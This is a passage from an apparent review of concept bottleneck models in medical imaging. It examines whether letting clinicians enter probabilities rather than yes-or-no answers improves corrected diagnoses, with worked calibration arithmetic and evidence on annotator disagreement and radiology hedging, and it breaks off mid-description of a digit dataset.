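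The test is much less informative about clinicians, partly because the "true" value is often one reader's opinion. In the ultrasound study, a second radiologist annotated 900 of the images. Bunnell and colleagues compared the two readers on 620 lesions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa was 0.73 for the lesion's margin and 0.31 for posterior features. If the second radiologist had made the corrections, she would often have entered a value that counts as wrong in the simulation. The researchers had also removed 172 images because the first radiologist was unsure of a finding or of the lesion's location, so the simulation left out the cases where a real user would be most likely to hesitate.

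All these experiments measure the model's accuracy after a correction. Koh and colleagues thought their knee results suggested that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that showing this would take careful studies with people. Patrício and colleagues went further and concluded that their results emphasise the value of human supervision, although no human supervised the model in their experiments. None of the experiments compares the corrected model with what the person correcting it would have decided unaided. Someone who can grade ten findings on a knee X-ray without error could probably have graded the knee. A real user will also get some findings wrong. When Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, the standard CBM kept only 42% of the gain from perfect corrections.

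## The argument for letting people state how sure they are

A radiologist who is right about 80% of findings often has some idea which of her answers might be wrong. If the software accepts only "present" or "absent", she cannot record her doubt, and a guess changes the diagnosis as much as a firm observation. An uncertain intervention lets her enter a probability instead. Whether this makes the diagnosis more accurate depends on what her number means and how the software uses it.

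### Two meanings of "human-like uncertainty"

The phrase "human-like uncertainty" can refer to two properties, and a model can have either without the other. The first is that the model accepts a person's stated probability, such as 0.6 for a bone spur. The second is that the model's own uncertainty resembles that of people, so that it gives about 0.6 for an X-ray on which six out of ten radiologists see a spur.

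*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) defines resemblance precisely by saying that, for each case, the model's probabilities should equal the proportions of people who choose each answer. For a yes-or-no finding, the error is the difference between the model's probability of yes and the proportion of people who say yes. If 60% of people say yes for a film and the model gives 0.9, it is off by 0.3. Ordinary calibration instead compares probabilities with the facts over many films.

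The uncertainty of standard image classifiers does not closely match human disagreement. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight classifiers with people who had labelled the same photographs of objects and faces. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On half of the object photographs, all eight models gave the same answer although the annotators disagreed. That figure probably overstates the problem, because about 50 people labelled each object photograph and a single careless answer counted as disagreement.

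Accepting a person's probability changes the value that enters the model during a correction. A model whose uncertainty resembles people's could help before the correction, by flagging films on which a second reader might disagree. But its uncertainty is a poor guide to which finding a clinician should check, because it would send her the findings that people find hard. The most useful finding to check is one that the model is unsure about and the clinician can see clearly. Collins and colleagues likewise warn against asking about concepts that both the model and the person struggle with.

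### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Clinicians are sometimes unsure whether a finding is present.
2. Making them answer "present" or "absent" discards information.
3. A calibrated probability has a lower expected error than a forced answer.
4. A more accurate concept value leads to a more accurate diagnosis.

If all four hold, letting clinicians state probabilities should improve the model's accuracy after a correction. The argument does not cover effects on the clinician's own accuracy or the patient's health.

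Few people would dispute the first premise, that people are often unsure of their judgements. Even the radiologist who annotated the breast ultrasound images was unsure of some findings. Matthew Barker, a co-author of the study by Collins and colleagues, says in the University of Cambridge news article *How sure is sure?* that decades of behavioural research show people are "almost never 100% certain".

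The second premise is true in that 0.55 and 0.95 both become "present", but the lost information might be useless. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, tested this with general-purpose language models instead of CBMs. They gave each model a list of a bird's attributes and asked it to pick the species from seven to nine candidates. In one condition they added how sure the annotator had been of each attribute ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely") and left the list otherwise unchanged. Three text-only models improved in every test, by 2 to 8 points on a measure that weights all species equally. Models that also received the photograph gained about 2 points at most. The same three text-only models gained 0.25 to 9 points when judging whether skin lesions were malignant, although there the certainty came from image classifiers. In a further test with pictures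 of places, models scored 14 to 20 points lower when the certainty scores were attached to the wrong attributes than when they were attached to the right ones, so the benefit came from information about which evidence was doubtful.

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. Lower is better. Take the films on which a radiologist thinks she sees a spur but is right only 60% of the time:

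```
She must say "present":  0.6 × (1 − 1)²   + 0.4 × (1 − 0)²   = 0.40
She says 0.6:            0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24
```

If she is right with probability p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from her real uncertainty about the finding and is the same whatever she states. The second term is the penalty for stating something other than p. If she is forced to answer "present", q is 1 and the penalty is (1 − p)², which shrinks quickly as she becomes more certain.

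| How often she is right | Forced "present" | Calibrated probability | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

Letting her state a probability is therefore worth a lot on doubtful findings and almost nothing on clear ones.

### From a better concept value to a better diagnosis

The fourth premise needs more care, because software can use a probability in two ways. Suppose the radiologist enters 0.6 for bone spurs in the earlier knee model, with joint space narrowing held at 0.9 and sclerosis at 0.5. The disease logit is then −0.7 + 2.5·c1. The software can insert 0.6 as the value of c1, as in the earlier example, or it can compute the diagnosis with and without a spur and average the two results:

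```
Inserting:  f(0.6) = sigmoid(−0.7 + 2.5 × 0.6) = 0.69
Averaging:  0.6 × f(1) + 0.4 × f(0) = 0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.65
```

The two methods give different results because f is nonlinear. The sigmoid is steeper in the middle than near 0 and 1, so moving c1 60% of the way from 0 to 1 produces 68% of the rise in the probability of disease.

If an expert puts the chance that a knee has a spur at 0.6, the chance of disease is a weighted average of the chance with a spur and the chance without one, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. This follows from the law of total probability. Applying that law to uncertain evidence is called Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) state that the rule requires that whatever made the expert say 0.6 carry no further information about the disease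 once we know whether there is a spur. This condition fails if she leaned towards "spur" partly because the whole joint looked arthritic.

The gap between 0.69 and 0.65 is small, but it grows when one finding nearly decides the diagnosis. If the logit is −4 + 8·c1, the probability of disease is 0.98 with a spur and 0.02 without one. A 60% chance of a spur should then mean about a 60% chance of disease. Averaging gives 0.60, but inserting gives 0.69 again. If she enters 0.3, averaging gives 0.31 and inserting gives only 0.17, so in both cases inserting makes the diagnosis more extreme than her evidence warrants.

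Even so, inserting 0.6 is much better than forcing an answer. In the original example, if 0.65 is the right probability of disease, forcing "present" (which gives 0.86) adds 0.044 to the expected squared error of the diagnosis, while inserting 0.6 adds 0.002. The fourth premise holds here under either method.

This assumes that f(1) and f(0) are good estimates of the chance of disease with and without a spur, which is most plausible when f learned from the annotated concepts. If f learned from the concept predictor's scores instead, it may respond badly to the 0 and 1 that averaging feeds it, as the ultrasound model did to 0.99. Inserting keeps the input within the range f saw in training, but f learned what a score of 0.6 from the concept predictor implies, and a radiologist's 0.6 may imply something else. Both methods also erase any information about other findings that leaked into the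 score.

Strictly, the software should average over the other uncertain findings too. Three findings have eight combinations, and if the findings are independent, the answer changes from 0.65 to 0.64. Each further finding doubles the number of combinations, so with a long list a program has to sample them. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes CBMs with "hard" concepts, in which the model samples a 0 or 1 for each concept using that concept's predicted probability and passes only these draws to the label predictor.

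Averaging over hard values can also limit leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on artificial data in which the concepts were useless for predicting the label. A model that passed on its unrounded scores still predicted the label accurately, which it could only do through leakage. When the researchers ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random variation, rounded its scores each time and averaged the resulting predictions, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should with useless concepts. On two datasets designed to make uncertainty about concepts matter, this averaging was more accurate than a single set of rounded values.

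### Overwriting the model's value or combining the two

Both calculations discard the concept predictor's estimate of 0.2. That is hard to justify when the person is unsure. If another bone hides the edge of the joint and she enters 0.5 because she can't tell, her 0.5 replaces the model's estimate, even if that estimate was a well-founded 0.95.

The alternative is to treat the two numbers as two pieces of evidence. If they are independent, one multiplies the odds and divides by the prior odds, which reflect how common spurs are:

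```
combined odds = model's odds × clinician's odds / prior odds
              = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.4) / 1
              = 0.375,  a probability of about 0.27
```

The result is below one half because the model's odds of 4 to 1 against a spur outweigh her odds of 3 to 2 in favour. It also depends on the prior assumption that half of all films show a spur. If only a fifth do, the model's 0.2 is the same as the base rate, so it adds no evidence and the combined probability is 0.6.

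The right method depends on what the radiologist meant. Munk and colleagues contrast Jeffrey's rule, which takes her stated probability as the new probability of the finding, with Judea Pearl's "virtual evidence", which treats it as evidence to combine with what the model already implies. The two can give very different answers, and *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) notes that there is no widely accepted view on how to interpret uncertain evidence. But a software designer can settle which method to use for a given system. If the radiologist has seen the model's 0.2 and already allowed for it, her 0.6 should overwrite it, because combining them would count the model's evidence twice. If she gave 0.6 from the film alone, combining makes more sense. So the software needs to make clear which it is asking for, and it should show the model's value before she answers if it asks for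 her overall view, but only afterwards if it asks for her independent reading.

Even if a clinician reads the film alone, her estimate is unlikely to be independent of the model's. Independence here means that, among films that show a spur, the model's estimate doesn't help predict hers, and likewise among films that don't. But both estimates come from the same image. A shadow that resembles a spur may mislead both the clinician and the model, and underexposure may hide a real spur from both. If each gives a probability of 0.8 because of the same shadow, multiplying the odds (with an even prior) produces a probability of 0.94, although there is only one piece of evidence.

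Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, recommend multiplication when people have separate private information. When they have the same information and merely interpret it differently, they recommend a geometric average, which leaves two estimates of 0.8 at 0.8. The choice of rule makes a large difference in the knee example (the last column uses averaging, with the other two findings held fixed):

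| What the software does | Probability of a spur | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model's value | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Multiplies the odds (separate evidence) | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Takes the geometric average (same evidence) | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Overwrites with her value | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Switching between inserting and averaging changed the diagnosis by 0.04, while the values these rules give span 0.21 and fall on both sides of 0.5. A radiologist's information only partly overlaps with the model's, since she may also know the patient's history. If she gave 0.6 without seeing the model's value, the right answer is therefore probably between the second and third rows.

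People who combine the numbers in their heads face the same problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats an AI's advice as independent of her own judgement although both rely on some of the same evidence. In their mathematical model, when this overlap in evidence is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes such a person's decisions worse than no advice would. Seeing the AI's confidence can also change a person's own. Participants in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) became about as confident as the AI they worked with, which improved some people's calibration and worsened others'.

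### Published methods for combining human and model answers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use a person's answers without asking for probabilities. They estimate from past cases how often the person gives each answer for each true label, then multiply those rates by the model's calibrated probabilities. On one set of everyday photographs, the error rate was 4.6% for the person alone, 6.1% for the model alone and 2.9% for the two combined. As few as ten labelled examples were enough to fit the method. It assumes that the person's answers and the model's outputs are independent given the true label. Kerrigan and colleagues say this is unlikely to hold exactly, though the dependence in their data appeared weak.

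Using an expert's track record is a serious alternative to uncertain interventions. Suppose a radiologist reports a spur on 60% of films that have one and on 40% of films that don't. The software can then discount her "present" to odds of 3 to 2 and arrive at the same 0.27 without asking how sure she is. But it would give every "present" from her the same weight, while a stated probability could distinguish an obvious spur from a doubtful one.

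*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that uses both human and machine confidence. People classified noisy photographs and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the method estimated from the data how strongly human and machine confidence were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people. Human and machine confidence were therefore not independent, but a machine still added more new information than a second person would have. The photographs showed things like bears and ovens, and the correlation could well be higher for a faint spur on an X-ray.

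*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows why such methods need data on how people and models behave together. Suppose a radiologist and a model each give calibrated probabilities, and a fixed rule turns the two numbers into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it will be less accurate than the worse of the two. This is because one party's probabilities can stop being calibrated once the other's are known. For example, suppose the radiologist gives a 0.6 probability of a spur on each of 100 films, and 60 of them show one. The model gives 0.2 on 40 of these films, and only 10 of those 40 show a spur. She is calibrated overall, but when she gives 0.6 and the model gives 0.2, the true frequency is 25%.

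The theorem allows one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. The perfect expert in the simulations fits this description. The guarantee does not hold for uncertain interventions, so a developer who wants to combine probabilities has to check the results on real pairs of answers.

One way to use such data is to recalibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, so that the model's 0.2 means a 20% chance even on films where she says 0.6. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that this condition, a form of "multicalibration", is enough for a rational person to make the best decision from the two confidence values. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports that such recalibration improved decisions in a card game with 703 participants.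 All these methods deal with a single final answer, whereas a CBM would need paired records for every finding, including the rare ones.

### Objections

People are often badly calibrated, so the probabilities they enter may be wrong. Under the Brier formula, a stated probability q still has a lower expected error than a forced "present" whenever q lies between 2p − 1 and 1, where p is the chance that "present" is correct. If a radiologist is right 60% of the time but says 0.8, her expected error is 0.28, compared with 0.40 for a forced "present". Overconfidence is therefore no reason to force an answer, since a forced answer is the most overconfident one she could give. Underconfidence is a better reason, because if she is right 95% of the time but says 0.7, her expected error is 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a forced "present".

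Collins and colleagues reply that forcing people to express certainty they don't have may be worse than accepting imperfect probabilities, and that software could learn to correct each person's errors from a few answers. Training may also help, since Ma, Shi and Wang (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that calibrating people's self-confidence improved the joint performance of people and an AI. Researchers would need to measure how well people are calibrated about concepts.

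Collins and colleagues acknowledge that annotators take substantially longer when they have to express uncertainty, and Kerrigan and colleagues left out human confidence partly for this reason. Since a probability adds almost nothing when a radiologist is nearly certain, the software could accept "present" or "absent" by default and make expressing uncertainty optional. Choosing from three levels of confidence, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, would be quicker than giving a number, but someone would then have to decide what number "probably" stands for. A fair test would give radiologists the same amount of time with either method, because one who answers only "present" or "absent" might be able to check one more finding.

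A probability separates a clinician's belief about a finding from the decision about what to do, which also depends on the harm of a missed disease or an unnecessary treatment. A forced yes-or-no answer mixes the two. One reader may say "present" at 30% because she is afraid of missing something, while another waits until 70%, and nobody could tell from their answers that they used different standards. Probabilities may also hide a judgement that a clinician ought to make, since a radiologist could enter 0.5 for every faint spur and leave the diagnosis to the software.

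Giving readers feedback on their Brier scores, where lower is better, could discourage lazy hedging. A reader who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the films show, while one who is right 90% of the time and states 90% confidence scores 0.09. Scoring requires a trustworthy reference answer, however, and for many findings the only reference is another reader's opinion.

The objection is strongest when the clinician could resolve the doubt herself, for example by measuring the height of a skin lesion when the photograph doesn't show it. An answer of 0.5 doesn't show why she is unsure, so the software would need to prompt her to say whether the image is unclear or she would like a colleague's opinion.

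## Measurements of how people express uncertainty about concepts

Whether uncertain interventions help depends on the probabilities clinicians would enter, and very few datasets record them. Researchers rely on four kinds of evidence: words such as "probably", probabilities that people enter, disagreement between annotators, and hedging phrases in clinical reports. A CBM needs a number for each concept, and the other three kinds of evidence are almost as hard to convert into one as words such as "probably".

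### Confidence words

The crowdworkers who first annotated the CUB bird photographs chose "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" for each group of attributes, such as beak shape. Choosing a word is quick, but one annotator may use "probably" to mean 60% confident and another to mean 90%, and anyone who uses the data has to pick one number for both.

It is also unclear which options the doubt covers. Collins and colleagues call doubt "narrow" if it concerns a few of the options and "broad" if it concerns all of them. For example, an annotator choosing among six beak shapes might select "dagger-like" and "probably", which a researcher takes to mean 70%. The remaining 30% could belong to a few of the other five shapes or be spread across all of them.

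| Beak shape | Narrow doubt | Broad doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Dagger-like | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pointed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2.2 |

In the broad version, every rejected option gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the total is 2.2 even though only one option can describe the bird's beak. The annotator's answer fits both columns, and Collins and colleagues found that the choice between them can substantially change how much a correction helps. Doubt in medicine is often narrow. For example, a dermatologist who can't judge a raised lesion's height from a photograph may hesitate between "plaque" and "nodule" but be certain it is not an ulcer.

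### The UElic interface and the CUB-S dataset

Collins and colleagues built an interface called UElic in which people enter the probabilities directly. It shows a photograph and one concept group with all its options. The annotator selects the options she finds plausible and drags a bar for each to a value between 0 and 100. Options she doesn't select count as zero, so she doesn't have to rate every one. If a bird's back is hidden, for example, she can spread her probability over several patterns.

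Eighty-nine people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each annotated two photographs on all 28 concept groups. Their 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 soft labels make up the CUB-S dataset. Participants earned $9 an hour, with a bonus of up to $10 an hour. The bonus was meant to encourage careful answers, but everyone received it.

The photographs came from CUB's test set, and the researchers deliberately included difficult ones. About half were images that both CBMs and CEMs had misclassified in all four training runs, which are the images where a model most needs correcting. If these images are also harder for people, CUB-S overstates how uncertain people would be about an ordinary bird photograph.

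The most common answers were 0 and 100. Answers also peaked at 50, where the interface initially sets each bar, so some annotators may have just left the bar alone. Most people's probabilities added up to about 100 per group, but a significant number of people regularly went over. Higher totals make sense for colours, since a bird can be both black and white, but Collins and colleagues think overconfidence also played a part. Totals were nearly always close to 100 for eye colour but varied widely for upperparts colour. Annotators rarely chose "buff" even when it was the right word, perhaps because few people use it, so a zero for "buff" may reflect the annotator's vocabulary rather than what she saw.

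### How well calibrated the bird annotators were

Collins and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error (ECE) for each annotator. Most were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people understated the probability of attributes they rated as unlikely and overstated the probability of those they rated as very likely. Collins and colleagues suggest that people saved effort by selecting only a few options, which left the others at zero, and by rounding high probabilities up to 100.

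The ECE makes the annotators look better calibrated than they were on the attributes they had doubts about, because most options are obviously wrong for any given bird. Hardly any birds are purple, for example, and everyone who leaves "purple" at zero gets credit for a correct answer. Suppose someone annotates 20 birds on a group of ten options, exactly one of which is right for each bird. For each bird, she correctly leaves eight options at zero, then gives 0.9 to her favourite and 0.1 to the runner-up. Her favourite is right for only 60% of the birds, but the correct zeros lower her ECE.

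```
160 answers of 0,   present   0% of the time:  gap 0
 20 answers of 0.9, present  60% of the time:  gap 0.3
 20 answers of 0.1, present  40% of the time:  gap 0.3

ECE over all answers:    (160 × 0 + 20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.3) / 200 = 0.06
ECE without the zeros:   (20 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.3) / 40            = 0.30
```

The ECE of 0.30 is more relevant to uncertain interventions than the lower ECE of 0.06, because these interventions matter most for the options that are in doubt. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the correct zeros skew the result. Each annotator also saw only two birds, so the individual scores are noisy.

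The reference labels are another problem. Collins and colleagues decided which attributes were "correct" by averaging the original CUB annotations over all photographs of a species. They consider these labels a suitable approximation but stress that they are "not definitive ground truth". The average can be wrong for an individual bird. In many species the females are duller than the males, so someone who correctly calls a female brown may be marked wrong if most photographs show red males. The original annotators were not bird experts either, so the score partly measures agreement between two crowds. However, Collins and colleagues also checked annotations by hand and found that some of the errors were real.

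### Disagreement between clinicians about findings

Medical datasets seldom include readers' stated probabilities, but some have several readers per image, and the share who say a finding is present can serve as a probability. This share doesn't show how sure each reader was. If five radiologists each think a bone spur is 60% likely and have to answer yes or no, all five may say yes, which gives a share of 100%. If three are certain there is a spur and two are certain there isn't, the share is 60%, although nobody has any doubt. With only five readers, one careless answer also changes the share by 20 percentage points.

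Five radiologists labelled each of the 500 chest X-ray studies in CheXpert's test set. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five saw atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) in 32 studies and none saw it in 200. They disagreed on the remaining 268, more than half of the set. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) reports that the majority vote counts atelectasis as present in 153 studies, so only about one in five of these "present" labels was unanimous. A simulated perfect expert using the majority labels would mark atelectasis as present in all 153 with complete certainty.

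Dermatologists also disagree about individual findings. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five observers assessed 200 images taken with a dermatoscope, a lit magnifying lens for examining skin. About half of the lesions were melanomas. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers), ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks, with most findings between 0.3 and 0.5. Two observers had less than five years' experience with dermoscopy, which may have lowered agreement.

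Even experts with long experience can disagree about which features an image shows. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a study with 20 experts, each with at least ten years' experience. The 248 images came from clinicians who had been asked for excellent examples of particular features, and five experts assessed each image. Agreement was poor to moderate on 24 of the 31 features. Kentley and colleagues then merged similar features into broader ones and used an app to ask a new group of dermatologists and a crowd yes-or-no questions about six of these. The table shows the median kappa between pairs of readers.

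| Finding | Experts, choosing from 31 detailed features | Dermatologists, yes or no | Crowd, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Globules | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Lines | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Network structures | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Vessels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The differences between findings are mostly larger than the differences between groups of readers, so assuming one level of human uncertainty for all concepts makes little sense. Both the crowd and the dermatologists answered most slowly on images that readers disagreed about. Response time might therefore indicate doubt without requiring an extra question.

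Experts may still disagree after discussing their assessments. *Actinic keratosis metrics*, a review of methods for counting rough, sun-damaged patches of skin, describes a 2013 study in which twelve dermatologists examined the same nine patients before and after a discussion. Reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 before the discussion and from 0.12 to 0.66 afterwards, depending on what they counted.

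Averaging people's annotations can also discard useful information, because the amount of disagreement may be related to the diagnosis. *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) compared the outlines that different people drew around the same lesion. Agreement between the outlines was related to whether the lesion was malignant, as one might expect, since many malignant lesions have irregular borders that are hard to trace.

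### What CheXpert's "uncertain" labels mix together

Clinical reports record doubt on a much larger scale, but in words. The program that labeled CheXpert's training data from reports marked atelectasis as uncertain in 15.7% of studies, about as often as it marked it positive. It marked pneumonia as uncertain in 8.3% and positive in 2.4%, but fractures as uncertain in only 0.3%. The "uncertain" label has no degrees, so "probably pneumonia" and "pneumonia cannot be excluded" may both receive it. Researchers often replace the label with 0, 0.5 or 1.

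The label includes the program's own mistakes as well as radiologists' doubt and ambiguous wording. Irvin and colleagues tested the program on 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists, using the F1 score, which is 1 if a program finds every uncertain mention and raises no false alarms. The score averaged 0.77 across the findings but was only 0.29 for lung opacity. *CheXbert* (2020) gives an example of such a mistake. A radiologist wrote that some areas "could well reflect" consolidation, and the program marked the opacity as uncertain, although the radiologist doubted only its cause. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) points out that such programs cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty and cites a classification with nine types.

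To measure how much the ambiguity of the "uncertain" label matters, Jain and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the 500 test studies: one radiologist's labels, based only on the summary section of each written report, and the majority vote of the five radiologists who had seen the images. For atelectasis, kappa was 0.46 if every "uncertain" counted as agreeing with the vote and −0.01 if every one counted as disagreeing. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the range was much narrower, from 0.51 to 0.61. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) reports that the program's F1 score for atelectasis was 0.30 when "uncertain" counted as absent and 0.51 when it counted as present, so atelectasis was probably present in many of the uncertain cases.

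Reports and images sometimes differ for reasons other than doubt. Radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed, and a program then treats the finding as missing or absent. A radiologist who has seen last week's film may also report "decreased" fluid, while someone looking at the new film alone would see too little fluid to report.

### Turning radiologists' phrases into probabilities

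Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, tried to recover the degrees of certainty that an "uncertain" label discards. They found 2,066 hedged findings in 1,473 chest X-ray reports. The most common hedge was "or", which appeared 373 times, compared with 239 for "likely" and 215 for "may". A phrase such as "atelectasis or consolidation" expresses doubt about which of the two findings is present. If a CBM receives 0.5 for each finding and treats them as independent, it assigns a 25% chance to neither being present, a possibility the radiologist may have ruled out.

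In earlier work, experts gave inconsistent ratings when asked to rate single phrases. Context also changes a phrase's meaning, so "probably pneumonia" is not the same as "probably pneumonia given patient history". Rabaey and colleagues instead had four language models compare pairs of sentences and decide which expressed more certainty, then used the results to rank 42 phrases. Six clinicians judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 66% to 86% of them. To convert the ranking into probabilities, the researchers set values for the top and bottom phrases and fitted an S-shaped curve between them, so the exact probability for a phrase in the middle depends on the choice of curve.

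Surveys differ on how widely doctors share the meaning of these phrases. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, radiologists and emergency physicians understood 17 of 18 phrases alike, with "compatible with" as the exception. But *Communication in radiology* cites an earlier study in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly on how to rank 15 terms. Some groups have tried to standardize the meanings. In *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, cancer specialists assigned "suggestive of" a likelihood of about 75% and "possible" about 50%. This could work well for future reports, but it doesn't establish what radiologists meant by the same phrases in older ones. Radiologists also hedge for reasons other than doubt, including fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften bad news, according to *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology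 Reports After Educational Interventions*.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, checked radiologists' use of phrases such as "likely" against later evidence. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital and treated the CT report as the truth, since CT shows more detail. They represented each phrase by a range of probabilities, taken from a survey of radiologists, because "likely" doesn't mean exactly the same thing to everyone. The radiologists made the same two errors as the bird annotators: findings they called "possible" were present more often than the word suggests, and findings they called "likely" were present less often.

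The errors also varied by condition and radiologist. As a group, the radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection, so no single adjustment would fix both. Wang and colleagues also calculated the calibration error without statements of complete certainty. The same exclusion in CUB-S would remove its correct zeros.

These results call for caution because a language model extracted the findings from the reports and was less accurate on the CT reports, which also contain hedges. Patients who get both scans are also unusual, because an inconclusive X-ray is one reason to order a CT. The numbers come from a survey, so a radiologist could look miscalibrated only because she uses "likely" differently from her colleagues.

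Asking radiologists to choose a level on a certainty scale avoids some of this guesswork. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites two studies in which such scores tracked later results from tissue samples, one on appendicitis on CT and the other on the spread of prostate cancer beyond the gland on MRI. This shows that radiologists' stated certainty is informative, though scores can track the truth and still be consistently too high or too low.

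### When the diagnosis is also uncertain

Judging whether a correction helped requires knowing the right diagnosis. In dermatology, the usual standard is a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample, but pathologists agree only moderately with each other on these readings, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). The paper recommends scoring models against probabilities instead of a single majority answer.

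Few public datasets contain the individual judgements this requires. One exception is SCIN, a collection of skin photographs taken by patients, which records each dermatologist's possible diagnoses and confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) reports that, of 716 released cases reviewed by three dermatologists, all three considered the images good enough to grade in 318. Because of how the release stores the diagnoses, the researchers could match each set to a dermatologist in only 78 of those.

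No public study records how individual readers judged each of the roughly 25,000 skin images in ISIC 2019. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) therefore simulated nine dermatologists' votes per image, using typical rates of confusion between diseases. This makes every melanoma equally ambiguous, whether textbook or borderline, which the paper describes as a deliberate simplification. The simulated votes can't show which images real dermatologists would find difficult.

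### How far birds can stand in for patients

Some evidence supports using crowdworkers as a substitute for clinicians. The bird annotators and the Boston radiologists both gave estimates that were too extreme, and the dermoscopy crowd mostly struggled with the same findings as the dermatologists. But the dermoscopy crowd was far from a random sample of the public. Of the 190 users who gave their background, half were physicians or medical students, and Kentley and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who scored below 83% on images with known answers.

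Radiologists and people labelling bird photographs also tend to be unsure for different reasons. Someone looking at a bird photograph is usually unsure because a wing is hidden or a colour falls between two names. A radiologist may also be unsure because she has rarely seen the finding, and she can check the patient's history and earlier films to resolve the doubt. She may have legal reasons to hedge, while a Prolific participant has an incentive to finish quickly. Even among radiologists at one hospital, calibration varied by condition, so an error rate measured on beak shapes is unlikely to apply to lung findings.

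CUB-S is therefore a good test of whether a model can cope with rounded answers, untouched default values and totals above 100, all of which could occur with clinicians using a similar interface. It provides poor evidence of how often clinicians would be unsure of a particular finding, or how reliable their estimates would be when they say 70%. The prostate study comes closer to measuring these things, but it covers only one finding. Measuring them for a whole concept list would require several clinicians to enter a probability for every finding on the same images. It would also require a reference that doesn't depend on other people reading those images, such as a CT scan taken soon after the X-ray.

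## Computational tests of uncertain corrections

Collins and colleagues ran the main experiments on expressing a person's doubt as a number in a concept-based model. They took models trained on concept labels of 0 and 1, replaced predicted concepts with probabilities and measured the accuracy of the final answers. They then trained new models on probabilities and made the same corrections. The final label, such as the bird species, was certain throughout. A program entered every correction, so the results cover the accuracy of the model, not of anyone working with it.

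| Images | Label to predict | Source of the uncertain values |
|---|---|---|
| UMNIST: sets of ten handwritten digits | How many are ones | Random numbers |
| CheXpert: chest X-rays | "No Finding" | Random numbers, or "uncertain" marks from reports |
| CUB: bird photographs | Species | Annotators' confidence words |
| CUB-S: bird photographs | Species | Probabilities that 89 people entered |

Only one of the four uses medical images. The models were CBMs and CEMs whose two parts were trained jointly, so the results may not apply to models whose parts are trained separately. Most results appear only in plots, which show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

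### Blended digits

Collins and colleagues built UMNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example contains ten small pictures of a 0 or a 1. There is one concept per picture (whether it shows a 1), and the label is the number of ones. A setting δ, between 0 and 1, controls the uncertainty:

```
Picture shows a 0:  concept value drawn at random from 0 to δ
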